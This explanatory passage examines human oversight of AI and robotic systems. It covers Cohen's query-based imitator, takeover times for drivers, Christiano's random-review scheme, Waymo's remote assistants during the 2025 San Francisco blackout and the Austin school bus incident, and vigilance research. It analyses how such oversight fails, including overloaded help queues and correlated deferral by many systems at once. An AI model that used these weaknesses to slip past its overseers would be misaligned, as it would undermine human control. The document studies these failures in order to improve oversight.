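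They measured success as return on human effort, the average reward per robot divided by the average time each person spends helping. In simulations with 100 robots and ten helpers, their rule scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. When 100 walking robots shared one helper, they fell faster than the helper could reset them. Return on effort was highest with ten helpers, and the robots completed hardly more tasks with 50 helpers than with 25.

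However, the helpers in these simulations were trained programs. The model also assumes that they switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation, so it leaves out the switching burden that LazyDAgger was designed to reduce. Return on human effort counts only time spent helping, so it ignores the cost of keeping people on call. Because it averages over everyone available, adding a helper who does nothing improves the score. The favoured rule for assigning help also didn't always produce the best-trained robots. On a task where a robotic hand turns a cube, robots that had received help at random later completed 7,360 tasks without further teaching, against 6,033 for those helped under the favoured rule.

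The test with real people used four robot arms pushing blocks, with two of the researchers as helpers. Hoque and colleagues' rule again did best, but only by a small margin. They suggest the margin was small partly because of how the robots measured uncertainty. When two pushes are equally good, a person may choose either, and a robot that has learned this looks uncertain even though it needs no help. Cohen's imitator avoids this mistake in principle, because it asks for help only when its models disagree.

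### Robot fleets in 2026

Recent experiments involve many more robots and often give the human a simpler job than choosing actions. They do this because, according to a survey by Gao and colleagues, a robot can learn from its results when expert actions are expensive and success is easy to check.

The largest of these experiments, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 two-armed robots on tasks such as folding shirts and packing phones into boxes. The robots first learned from demonstrations and then from people who watched them and took over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. These corrections raised average success over five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. Adding robots helped at first, but then progress levelled off on two of the harder tasks and reversed on a third, possibly because people couldn't monitor and correct so many robots.

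In the next stage, operators stopped supplying actions and only marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The robots trained on their own successful attempts, with extra weight on moments that resembled those just before a failure. Their average success rate rose to 97.3%. Human operators controlling the same robots remotely averaged about 81%, roughly the same as the robots had achieved after training on human corrections.

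This second stage drops the comparison with a demonstrator that Cohen's guarantee depends on. The operators judge only the result, so if a robot packs the phone in a way that no person would have chosen, the attempt still counts as a success and the robot learns to repeat it.

The operators also still had to label outcomes, reset the scene after each attempt and watch for danger. In the 96-robot run, all the robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. Packing a box takes two to three minutes, so 96 robots working without pause would finish 32 to 48 boxes a minute, and someone would have to judge and unpack each one.

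Pooling robots' experience has also helped in other recent work. In *SOP* (2026), training with four robots instead of one raised the success rate after three hours from 80.5% to 92.5%. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 robots learned from their own attempts and from occasional human interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks.

Close supervision is still common where the robot has to work reliably while it learns. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised every training attempt and could take over at any time. Human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. The share of time under human control generally fell as training went on, but the operator still had to be present throughout. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a simpler program make most of the corrections. The person gives one demonstration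 and steps in when the task is close to failing, and users reported a lower workload.

Calls can also waste time if the person can't help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains an exploring robot on past missions to predict whether it can make progress alone and whether an intervention would help. The robot calls when it is stuck and help is likely to work. In user studies, this improved performance and reduced workload.

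A robot also needs people less often if it can reset its own scene. In *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a robot alternates between a hard task, such as inserting a peg, and the easier task of undoing it, so each attempt sets up the next. If a reset fails, the arm returns to its resting position and training data collection pauses until an operator restores the scene. A slow response only delays data collection here, because the robot can safely do nothing while it waits.

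## A car that warns its human driver a few seconds ahead

A robot can wait for help with a half-folded shirt, but a car in traffic keeps moving. In a 2021 online discussion of Cohen's imitator, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski raised the problem that a car might ask for help just as it needs to swerve.

Cohen first answered that it makes no difference when the car asks for help. The imitator learns to do whatever the person would do if the car called on them at that moment. If someone who takes the wheel at the last instant would crash, the imitator will crash in that situation whether it asks or not. This defence is odd because it means the car would reproduce a startled driver's lapses in all of its driving. Demski replied that the human would then have to act as though they were driving forever, however good the car became. Otherwise the car would copy someone who could have handled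 the situation if already driving but was sipping a drink instead.

### Cohen's proposal

Cohen then suggested that the car give notice.

1. A few timesteps ahead, the program works out whether it might soon need to ask.
2. If so, it alerts a person in a driving simulator, whose screens show the car's surroundings. The person starts to drive, but their steering has no effect on the car yet.
3. If the imitator does turn out to need help, control passes to the person, and the program learns from what they do.

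Cohen held that a driver who has had five seconds to take in the scene does not crash significantly more often than one who was driving all along. Many warnings would be false alarms, but a small team of drivers could serve many cars. He also wasn't sure driving was an important case for his theory, since it probably doesn't require general intelligence.

In theory, a small pool of drivers could cover many cars. Suppose a car needs help once every ten hours, 99 warnings in 100 are false alarms, and each warning occupies a driver for ten seconds. If warnings come at random, one driver covering 18 cars would already be busy for a third of the warnings. Ten drivers sharing 180 cars would all be busy for only about one warning in 50. But each driver would switch to a different car about every 20 seconds, and 99 times in 100 their driving would make no difference. They might not drive the way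 they would in a real car.

The simulator also poses a problem when the person brakes and the real car doesn't. The screens can show the real road, where the brakes will seem broken. Or they can show what would have happened if the car had braked, but then the person takes over a car that isn't where the screens showed it. That mismatch may be small after five seconds on a straight road, but it could matter a lot at a junction.

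### Three parts of the delay

Once a person is free to answer, the delay comes from the network, their reaction time, and the time they need to understand the scene. Advance notice affects each differently.

Network delay is the time video takes to reach the person plus the time a command takes to travel back. Robotaxi companies report delays of a fraction of a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second. Advance warning doesn't remove this delay, because the picture is slightly old however long the person has been watching. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on latency in remote operation, judged its participants' performance "good enough" but concluded that the field still needs studies in real-world conditions.

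Reaction time is the part researchers have measured most. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments in which a person took over from an automated car, almost all of them in simulators. It measured the time from an alarm, or from the start of a dangerous event, until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

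Much of this variation comes from urgency. Group averages were 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers who have time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. People were about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the experiments had participants do it repeatedly, so the averages probably understate how long a driver would take after months without a call.

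Takeover times can be shorter in real cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. Many of these drivers were presumably paid to watch the road, so they resemble the person Cohen has in mind more than a commuter with a tablet does.

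Crashes come from the slowest responses, so average times are a poor guide to crash risk. Claims Journal (2017) reports that Eriksson and Stanton found drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to respond when nothing was urgent. Liang and colleagues list another experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79, in a situation with little urgency. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of such data, about one in six would have needed more than five seconds just to touch the controls. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages also exclude people who never responded.

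Cohen's five seconds should therefore start when the person begins driving in the simulator, not when the alarm sounds. With a typical reaction time, the car would have to sound the alarm nearly eight seconds ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would travel more than 100 metres in that time.

### What a driver misses after five seconds

Drivers can react to a traffic scene faster than they can understand it. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report published by the UK government, divides awareness of the scene into perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A driver can see a parked van almost at once, but may take longer to work out that a pedestrian could step out from behind it.

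The closest test of Cohen's claim is *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016). One group of drivers in a simulator controlled the car throughout. The others spent more than a minute on a task inside the car, having been told not to look at the road, and resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard appeared. The researchers tracked eye movements to see whether each driver anticipated the hazard. Drivers who had controlled the car throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those given 4 seconds.

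That may understate the difference in safety. If the full-time drivers had spotted 80 of 100 hazards, for example, the short-notice drivers would have spotted about 57, and so missed more than twice as many (43 rather than 20). Most missed hazards don't lead to crashes, and the experiment didn't measure crash rates on real roads. But the result is evidence against the idea that five seconds' warning is nearly as good as having driven all along. *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) cites research estimating that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness.

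These drivers also had an advantage over Cohen's, because someone who looks up from a phone in their own car already knows the weather and which road they are on, while a person in a simulator may be seeing the street for the first time. The imitator would also call Cohen's drivers when its models were uncertain, and those situations are probably harder than average driving.

Zhang and colleagues note that several experiments found fast but hazardous takeovers, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or were under heavy mental load. Based on the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers seem to need about six seconds beyond their response time. Recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds in total.

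Cohen could lengthen the notice, since his proposal doesn't depend on its being five seconds. After twelve seconds of driving in the simulator, the person would probably drive much more like a full-time driver. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) tested a gentler early warning, a scent released three seconds before the alarm. Drivers given the scent took control an average of 2.12 seconds after the alarm, compared with 3.78 seconds for drivers who got the alarm alone. But the groups had only six and nine people, they faced different scenarios, and few people in the scent group remembered noticing a smell.

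Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve as the warning gets longer and then deteriorate, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The program also has to predict when it will be unable to tell what to do. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 167 metres in twelve seconds, but a child who runs out from behind a van may be visible only one second ahead. To have a driver ready for that, the car would have to give a warning whenever it came near a parked van. In a city, somebody would then be driving in the simulator nearly all the time, which was Demski's objection.

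The amount of notice also determines how useful the guarantee is, because the demonstrator in Cohen's proposal is a person who has just arrived. If drivers given short notice miss twice as many hazards as drivers given more, a perfect copy of them will too, just as the clerk's copy reproduced the clerk's inattention.

### People who answer from a distance

Companies that run driverless vehicles already employ people to assist the vehicles remotely. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, starts from the premise that these operators will inevitably be less aware of the situation than someone in the vehicle. Operators with long gaps between calls will also be tempted to read, and Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by 5.3 seconds on average.

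Researchers led by Coventry University asked experienced drivers to watch between three and nine simulated cars on screens and decide when a standby driver should step in. The drivers took 13 seconds on average to respond (Rogerson, 2025, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*). A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 180 metres in that time, and the standby driver would still have had to take over. People did best with about five cars. With three, some intervened too often. Rogerson writes that performance dropped considerably with nine, but the research paper, *Overloaded, underloaded, or in control*, reports in its abstract that people could handle nine for a short time without significant loss.

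In practice, the vehicle usually stops before a person takes charge. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual sequence, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle notifies the operator while it brings itself to a safe state, and the operator connects, assesses the scene and then takes over, most likely from a standstill. This removes the time pressure that made Cohen's five seconds matter, but someone still has to be ready, and EU rules require remote assistants to be available at all times.

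Stopping first gives the operator time to think, but they may not use it well. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 people supervised a simulated shuttle bus that had stopped at a busy junction because it couldn't get a signal from the traffic light. In each of 24 trials, they had to find a gap in the oncoming traffic and press a button to let the bus turn left. Fog cut visibility to 25 metres in half of the trials. People had more collisions in fog but took no longer to decide. When the software drew boxes around other road users, they took longer and had fewer collisions. The bus could have waited for a better gap, so the problem was what people could see and whether they realised how much they were missing.

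### Asking at random, without waiting for the answer

Paul Christiano, who had questioned Cohen about the number of queries, had earlier proposed a way to use human judgment without waiting for it. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes his idea. Each time the program needs a human judgment, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and sends the case to a person only on heads. Either way, it immediately acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted.

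The person's answer is used only to train the predictor, so it can arrive hours later. Consulting the person is not a query in the sense used so far, because the person doesn't choose the action. The coin makes the reviewed cases a random sample of all the cases, and the program can't identify them in advance. Enough reviews will therefore reveal a program that predicts badly overall.

In the invoice example, a program that makes 1,000 decisions an hour would consult the clerk about once every 100 hours. The clerk could spend an hour on the case, phoning the supplier and looking up old orders. The program would learn to predict what the clerk concludes after an hour's work, and could act on that prediction in a second. Christiano suggests that a good predictor may therefore do better than a human who has to decide on the spot. One clerk could serve 100 such programs, and nobody would have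 to be paid to be on call, since the cases can wait until morning.

The arrangement also deals with part of the fairness problem. The program acts in the same way and at the same moment whether the coin shows heads or tails, so the world can't respond differently to the cases that a person reviews. The person may still change, and Christiano concedes that someone who steps in once a century may forget what they are supposed to be doing. But he points out that one person can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines.

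This approach gives up help in unfamiliar cases. If a new kind of forged invoice appeared, Cohen's imitator would probably ask about it, since its models would disagree. Christiano's program would make its best guess, and the chance of the clerk reviewing that invoice would be 1 in 100,000. About 69,000 of the new forgeries would have to arrive before the clerk had an even chance of seeing one, and the program would already have acted on its guess by then. The guarantee for Cohen's imitator doesn't carry over to Christiano's program, because it relies on the human choosing the action in such cases.

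How much this matters depends on how well the program generalises. Christiano gives the example of a person who says "Please be careful with those boxes". A listener can infer that the speaker would object to any plan that involves dropping them, without having seen a box dropped. A program that understands people this well would rarely need to ask. Christiano accepts that a weak predictor will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught.

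Random consultation has one advantage over asking when in doubt, because a random sample also includes confident mistakes, like LazyDAgger's with the cloth, in proportion to how often they occur. If the clerk reviews 300 cases and agrees with the program every time, the program's error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. For a clerk who gets one case an hour, that takes seven or eight working weeks. Random checks are therefore useful for finding common mistakes, but far too slow for one-in-a-million disasters. A designer could use both methods, checking a random sample of all cases and asking immediately whenever the program is unsure and has time to wait.

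### Which tasks can wait

Whether the imitator has time to wait for a person depends on what happens in the meantime. An unanswered email stays in the inbox, and most senders won't notice an hour's delay. A proposed change to a computer program isn't added to the finished product until a reviewer approves it. For these tasks, a slow answer is expensive rather than dangerous. If a program writes code all night and the reviewer rejects one change at nine the next morning, the program may have to redo several others that depend on it. There are exceptions, such as a repair to software that attackers are already exploiting, but the employer can often anticipate them and arrange for someone to be on call.

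Driving, surgery and heavy machinery need a state in which it is safe to wait, though how long it stays safe varies. A surgical robot can hold its instruments still for a few seconds, but not for an hour while the patient is under anaesthetic. A drone can hover until its battery runs down. Engineers call a car's safe state a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping, at the roadside if possible.

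A stopped car can block a fire engine or force other drivers into the oncoming lane. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents in which driverless cars stopped and first responders, who had more urgent things to do, had to contact remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. If stopping on a fast road leads to a collision once in 10,000 times, and the action the imitator was unsure about would do so once in 50,000 times, the car should take that action.

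The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover pausing, because the pause comes from a rule the designer added rather than from imitation. Human drivers hardly ever stop in the middle of a junction to think, but if the program does so whenever it is waiting for an answer, such stops will no longer be rare. The imitator could instead learn how people stop when they have to, for example by watching ill drivers look for a lay-by. But it would then have to choose a stopping place by itself when it already doesn't know what to do.

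## Waymo's remote assistants: the 2025 blackout and the Austin school bus

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. When a car's software can't identify what is ahead or determine whether to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who views the scene on a screen in another city or country. Sometimes the car stays stopped in the road until the assistant answers.

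### Advice that the car can refuse

Waymo's remote assistants only advise the cars, whereas in Cohen's design the demonstrator's choice takes effect. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a specific request, an assistant responds, and the driving software uses or rejects the advice.

Cohen's guarantee doesn't apply, because the car's actions depend on the software as well as on the person who answers. A Waymo agent might only answer a question about the scene, such as whether a bus has its signals on, and leave the driving decision to the software. The agents also aren't demonstrators in the full sense, because the cars don't aim to copy them.

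A car's ability to refuse advice should help when the advice is out of date, for instance if an agent tells the car to go just as a pedestrian steps out. The seven American companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car that asks for help because it can't interpret the scene can only reject answers that conflict with something it has already detected. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the opposite possibility, that a car might reject everything its assistants suggest and stay where it is.

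### One agent for every 43 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so the fleet averaged about 340 miles and 34 rides per agent-hour.

Waymo doesn't say what it pays its remote assistants. If an agent costs $30 an hour, the weekly bill is about $353,000, or 88 cents a ride and 9 cents a mile. Each additional $10 an hour adds 29 cents a ride. The true average may be lower than $30, since half of the agents work abroad. At $30 an hour, a taxi driver who completes two rides an hour costs $15 a ride. The remote assistance estimate leaves out the people who talk to passengers and fetch stranded cars, but keeping someone on call still costs far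 less than putting a driver in every car.

Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars request help from remote assistants, and all seven refused to answer.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California from July to September 2026. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car that drives as much as the average Waymo did in February would stop for help nearly once a day, and each agent would handle a stop about every 36 minutes. If agents cost $30 an hour, each stop would cost $18.

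The cars probably send questions more often than the 161,824 stops suggest. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars, told companies in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) to count stops of at least 30 seconds in their fleet totals. If the 161,824 stops follow that definition, they exclude every question that an agent answered sooner or that a car sent while still moving.

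The number of queries per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although Waymo drove 18% more miles. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, and the cars' routes changed over the summer as Waymo halted and then resumed freeway driving. But so far the query rate shows no sign of the decline that Cohen's theorem implies for an imitator. If the rate stays flat, the number of queries will grow with total mileage, nearly half of which was driven without passengers.

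Waymo's fleet had reached about 4,000 vehicles by October 2026, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports a target of 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Regulators may slow the fleet's growth. In November, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after California intervened over incidents in construction zones, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

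Network delay is a small part of the time an answer takes. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 4 metres during the round trip to a US agent and 7 metres during the round trip to one abroad. Medians don't show the worst cases. May Mobility told Markey's office that its delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

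### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had few cars on the road, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

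The company at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a filing with the commission. The city responded in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on records from its fire, police and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this sequence:

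| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals fail. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own depots have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down. |
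| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park or recall the cars. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to move the car in the remaining cases, up to 64 by the city's estimate. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

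These figures don't directly measure the backlog of requests. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams and erratic human drivers. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at one, about three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait. Waymo didn't disclose the number of requests or the waiting times. It said only that responses took "longer than typical".

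The consequences for the city were still serious. The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, up from six the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo blocked a bus or other public transit vehicle, one of which ran 41 minutes late. The city considers the total of 42 a large undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

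The blackout also overloaded the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city's emergency operators were handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, so they had little time to wait for Waymo.

### How a queue overtakes the people who answer it

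In a simple model, a service that answers within seconds can fail within an hour. Suppose 1,000 imitators each ask a question after every two hours of work on average, or about eight questions a minute in total. Answers take a minute, so the 12 people on duty can give 12 a minute. If the questions come at random, about one in six has to wait, and the average wait across all questions is under three seconds.

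Now something makes each imitator ask three times as often, once every 40 minutes of work. The 12 people get 25 questions a minute and still give 12 answers, so the queue grows by 13 a minute at first. It grows more slowly as it gets longer, because an imitator that is already waiting doesn't ask anything else. With Q imitators waiting, the queue changes each minute by

$$\frac{1000 - Q}{40} - 12.$$

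This reaches zero when Q is 520. At that point, more than half of the fleet is standing still and each new question waits about 43 minutes. Q rises quickly, to about 115 waiting imitators after ten minutes, 275 after half an hour and 400 after an hour.

Recovery is also slow. If the cause disappears after an hour and the imitators go back to sending questions every two hours, the 12 people need nearly 80 more minutes to clear the queue because they have little spare capacity for old questions.

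Near the limit, small differences in capacity have a large effect on waiting times. Thirty people would have kept the average wait at about three seconds even at the tripled rate. If the original 12 had answered in 30 seconds instead of a minute, they would still have fallen slightly behind, but only about 40 imitators would have been left waiting, each for less than two minutes.

Robotaxis do worse than the imitators in this model because a stopped car creates problems for others. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other. When this happens, an agent may have to free one car before an answer can help another. He also suspects that the industry is bad at sorting and assigning requests when staff are overloaded, which could make delays spiral.

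Waymo's agents serve many cities, so in principle all of them could have helped with San Francisco, but even that might not have been enough. If 70 agents were on duty, as in February, and each answer took a minute, 829 cars could have kept them all busy by each asking once every 12 minutes. A car in a city can reach a traffic light every minute or two. This estimate is rough, since the 829 cars weren't all in the area at once and Waymo hasn't said how many agents were working.

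Pooling agents across a larger fleet makes the problem worse in one respect, because an employer who staffs for ordinary days has less slack, relative to its fleet, when a common cause sends in many questions at once. A team of 12 can keep waits short for 1,000 imitators on a normal day. Keeping waits equally short for 20,000 imitators takes about 180 people rather than 240, because random ups and downs partly cancel out in a large group. But a rise of about 10% in the number of questions would overload the 180, while the team of 12 could absorb a rise of 44%.

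### Whether they might all block at once

In 2021, Paul Christiano asked whether many AI systems that defer to humans might all block at once. The blackout is a partial example. Each car that waited at a junction did so as a precaution, and a single waiting car would have caused little trouble, but hundreds of long stops in one evening contributed to traffic jams and held up emergency services.

Human drivers also find dark signals confusing, but each can decide what to do without waiting for a shared pool of advisers. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a situation that is unclear to one is likely to be unclear to the others that meet it.

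Cohen's theorems don't address this because they cover one imitator with one demonstrator. When imitators share a demonstrator, the wait for an answer depends on the other imitators' requests. A designer could prove each car safe on its own and still not know what happens when 800 of them request help at once.

The blackout fell well short of Christiano's worst case. Most crossings went ahead without a long stop, and nearly all the cars that stopped eventually drove away. The agents could still reach the cars. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down the wireless networks, the cars might have been unable to get help.

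### What Waymo changed

Requests with the same cause often have the same answer, so if a power cut leads 300 cars to request help at dark signals, one person can answer all 300 at once. Waymo's main change is that it can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the software the context to cross dark signals with fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

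Waymo also set up an alert for sudden surges in questions about dead signals, so its staff can react earlier. In the model above, the queue grows fastest in its first minutes, so an early warning could help a lot. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a company representative admitted Waymo had handled the emergency line badly that day and said it now keeps a line open for large events.

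Waymo dealt with the overload mainly by having its cars request confirmation less often. Whether this makes them less safe depends on how useful the confirmations were. The checks did little except cause delay if agents almost always said yes, but dropping them removes some protection if agents said no even once in 500 times because a fire engine was coming through. Waymo hasn't published how often agents told a car to wait.

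The outage marker also deals with only one cause. An earthquake could close streets, start fires and cut communications at once, and the cars would need help with situations that no marker covers. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and exercises to test them. Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw the outage as evidence that governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

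It is unclear whether Waymo has also added capacity. At the March hearing, it declined to say when it would do so or how many remote operators it had per car in operation. Its own figures from two weeks earlier imply one operator for every 43 vehicles in the fleet.

In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting the effects and its messages to riders. In August, the staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of California in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks, citing the blackout. The staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

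### The school bus in Austin

Three weeks after the blackout, an agent answered a query from a Waymo car within the time the car was set to wait, but the answer was wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

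At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which requires traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

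The software correctly stopped the car, which set off again after a human gave it bad advice. This reverses the usual picture, in which a person catches the machine's mistake. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software classified this advice as dangerous.

A short calculation shows why refusing is difficult in such a case. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after a "No" the chance that the signals are active is

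$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%.$$

That is still far too high to justify driving past a bus with children around it. If agents are right only 90% of the time, the chance is 50%. Software that always follows an agent's answer would drive past the bus in either case. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't explained how its software weighs an agent's answer against what its sensors detect.

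The NTSB has established what question the car sent, what the agent replied and what the car did next. Its account, released on 3 March 2026, doesn't include why the agent said no, how clear a view they had or how long they looked. The NTSB was still investigating the probable cause at that time.

Markey's office wondered whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the agent saw an old picture because of a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the staff without US licences work overseas. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it left, so a picture half a second old would have shown them.

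Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars, including this one, for illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Waymo had already announced a recall in December to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB hasn't said whether remote agents played a part in the other incidents, so the evidence doesn't support blaming the agents for all of them.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. An imitator that accurately copied local drivers would sometimes do the same, and would still satisfy Cohen's guarantee. Waymo's cars have to drive better than local drivers, which is a reason not to build them as pure imitators.

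Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. With the numbers above, and if the agents' mistakes are independent, a second "No" would cut the chance that the signals are active from 8% to about 0.1%. The benefit would be smaller if both agents saw the same unclear picture. In Austin, a second opinion would have slightly delayed a car that had to wait for the bus anyway. At the dark signals in San Francisco, the same rule would have halved the number of cars the agents could serve.

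## Laboratory studies of people waiting for rare events

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied lapses like those of the invented clerk who lets 40 percent of forged invoices through because questions have become rare. During the war, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to look for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a watch should last.

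### Two hours with a clock hand

In Mackworth's test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a plain white dial, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to report each double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes the main versions, in which people watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between.

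*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly for the rest of it. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

People who took the half-hour break recovered completely. A telephone message after an hour, urging the watcher to try harder, also improved performance sharply, although waiting for the call made people worse at the test overall. Mackworth told another group to expect more double jumps when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference.

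A double jump came every 100 seconds on average, much more often than questions come from a good imitator. A demonstrator who gets one question in ten hours waits 360 times as long.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and find that performance declines over time in almost all of it. The size of the decline is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies and concluded that the loss was small when the signal stayed in one place. He attributed the larger losses with moving signals partly to tired eyes. None of the studies met his original criteria, so he relaxed them to have anything to analyse. Most studies had not measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and they typically tested each person in only one or two sessions.

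### Targets that almost never appear

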